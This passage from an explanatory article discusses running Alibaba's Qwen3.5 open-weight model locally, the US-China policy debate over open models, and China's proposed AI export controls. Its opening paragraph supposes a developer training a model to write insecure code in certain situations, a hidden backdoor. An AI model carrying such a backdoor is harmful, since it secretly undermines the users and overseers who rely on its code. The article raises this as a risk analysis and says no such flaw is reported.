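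Running a model locally does not remove every risk. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, saw no immediate cybersecurity problem but noted that this depends on how the developer trained the model. A developer could, for example, train a model to write insecure code in certain situations, and users would struggle to discover this by inspecting its 397 billion weights. No source here reports such a flaw in Qwen3.5. Any political bias also stays in the weights. CAISI has compared how closely Chinese models, including Qwen3.5's forerunner Qwen3-Next, follow Communist Party positions. Such bias would matter in a tool that summarises public comments on trade with China, for example, even if the tool ran on a secure server.

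### Open models as policy

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has argued that open models help China stay close to the frontier despite its limited computing power. A model's maker can learn more as more people use and adapt it. Qwen3.5 fits part of this argument, since outsiders wrote much of the software that runs it quickly and published methods for compressing and improving it. But US companies can also read those papers and use the weights, so the benefits don't go only to China.

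The argument for strong US open models is that, without them, a ban on Chinese models in government would leave agencies that need to run a model on their own servers with weaker choices. US open weights would also have drawbacks, since Chinese developers could build on them without fake accounts, and nobody could recall them if they turned out to be dangerous.

China wants to control some of its AI exports without giving up open releases. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website, an app or an API. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports.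 Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

Qwen3.5 should remain freely available under that exemption, and copies are already on servers around the world in any case. The rules could matter more for its successors, because even a simple licensing process would let Beijing delay or refuse the open release of a future Qwen flagship. In February 2026, that decision was largely Alibaba's.
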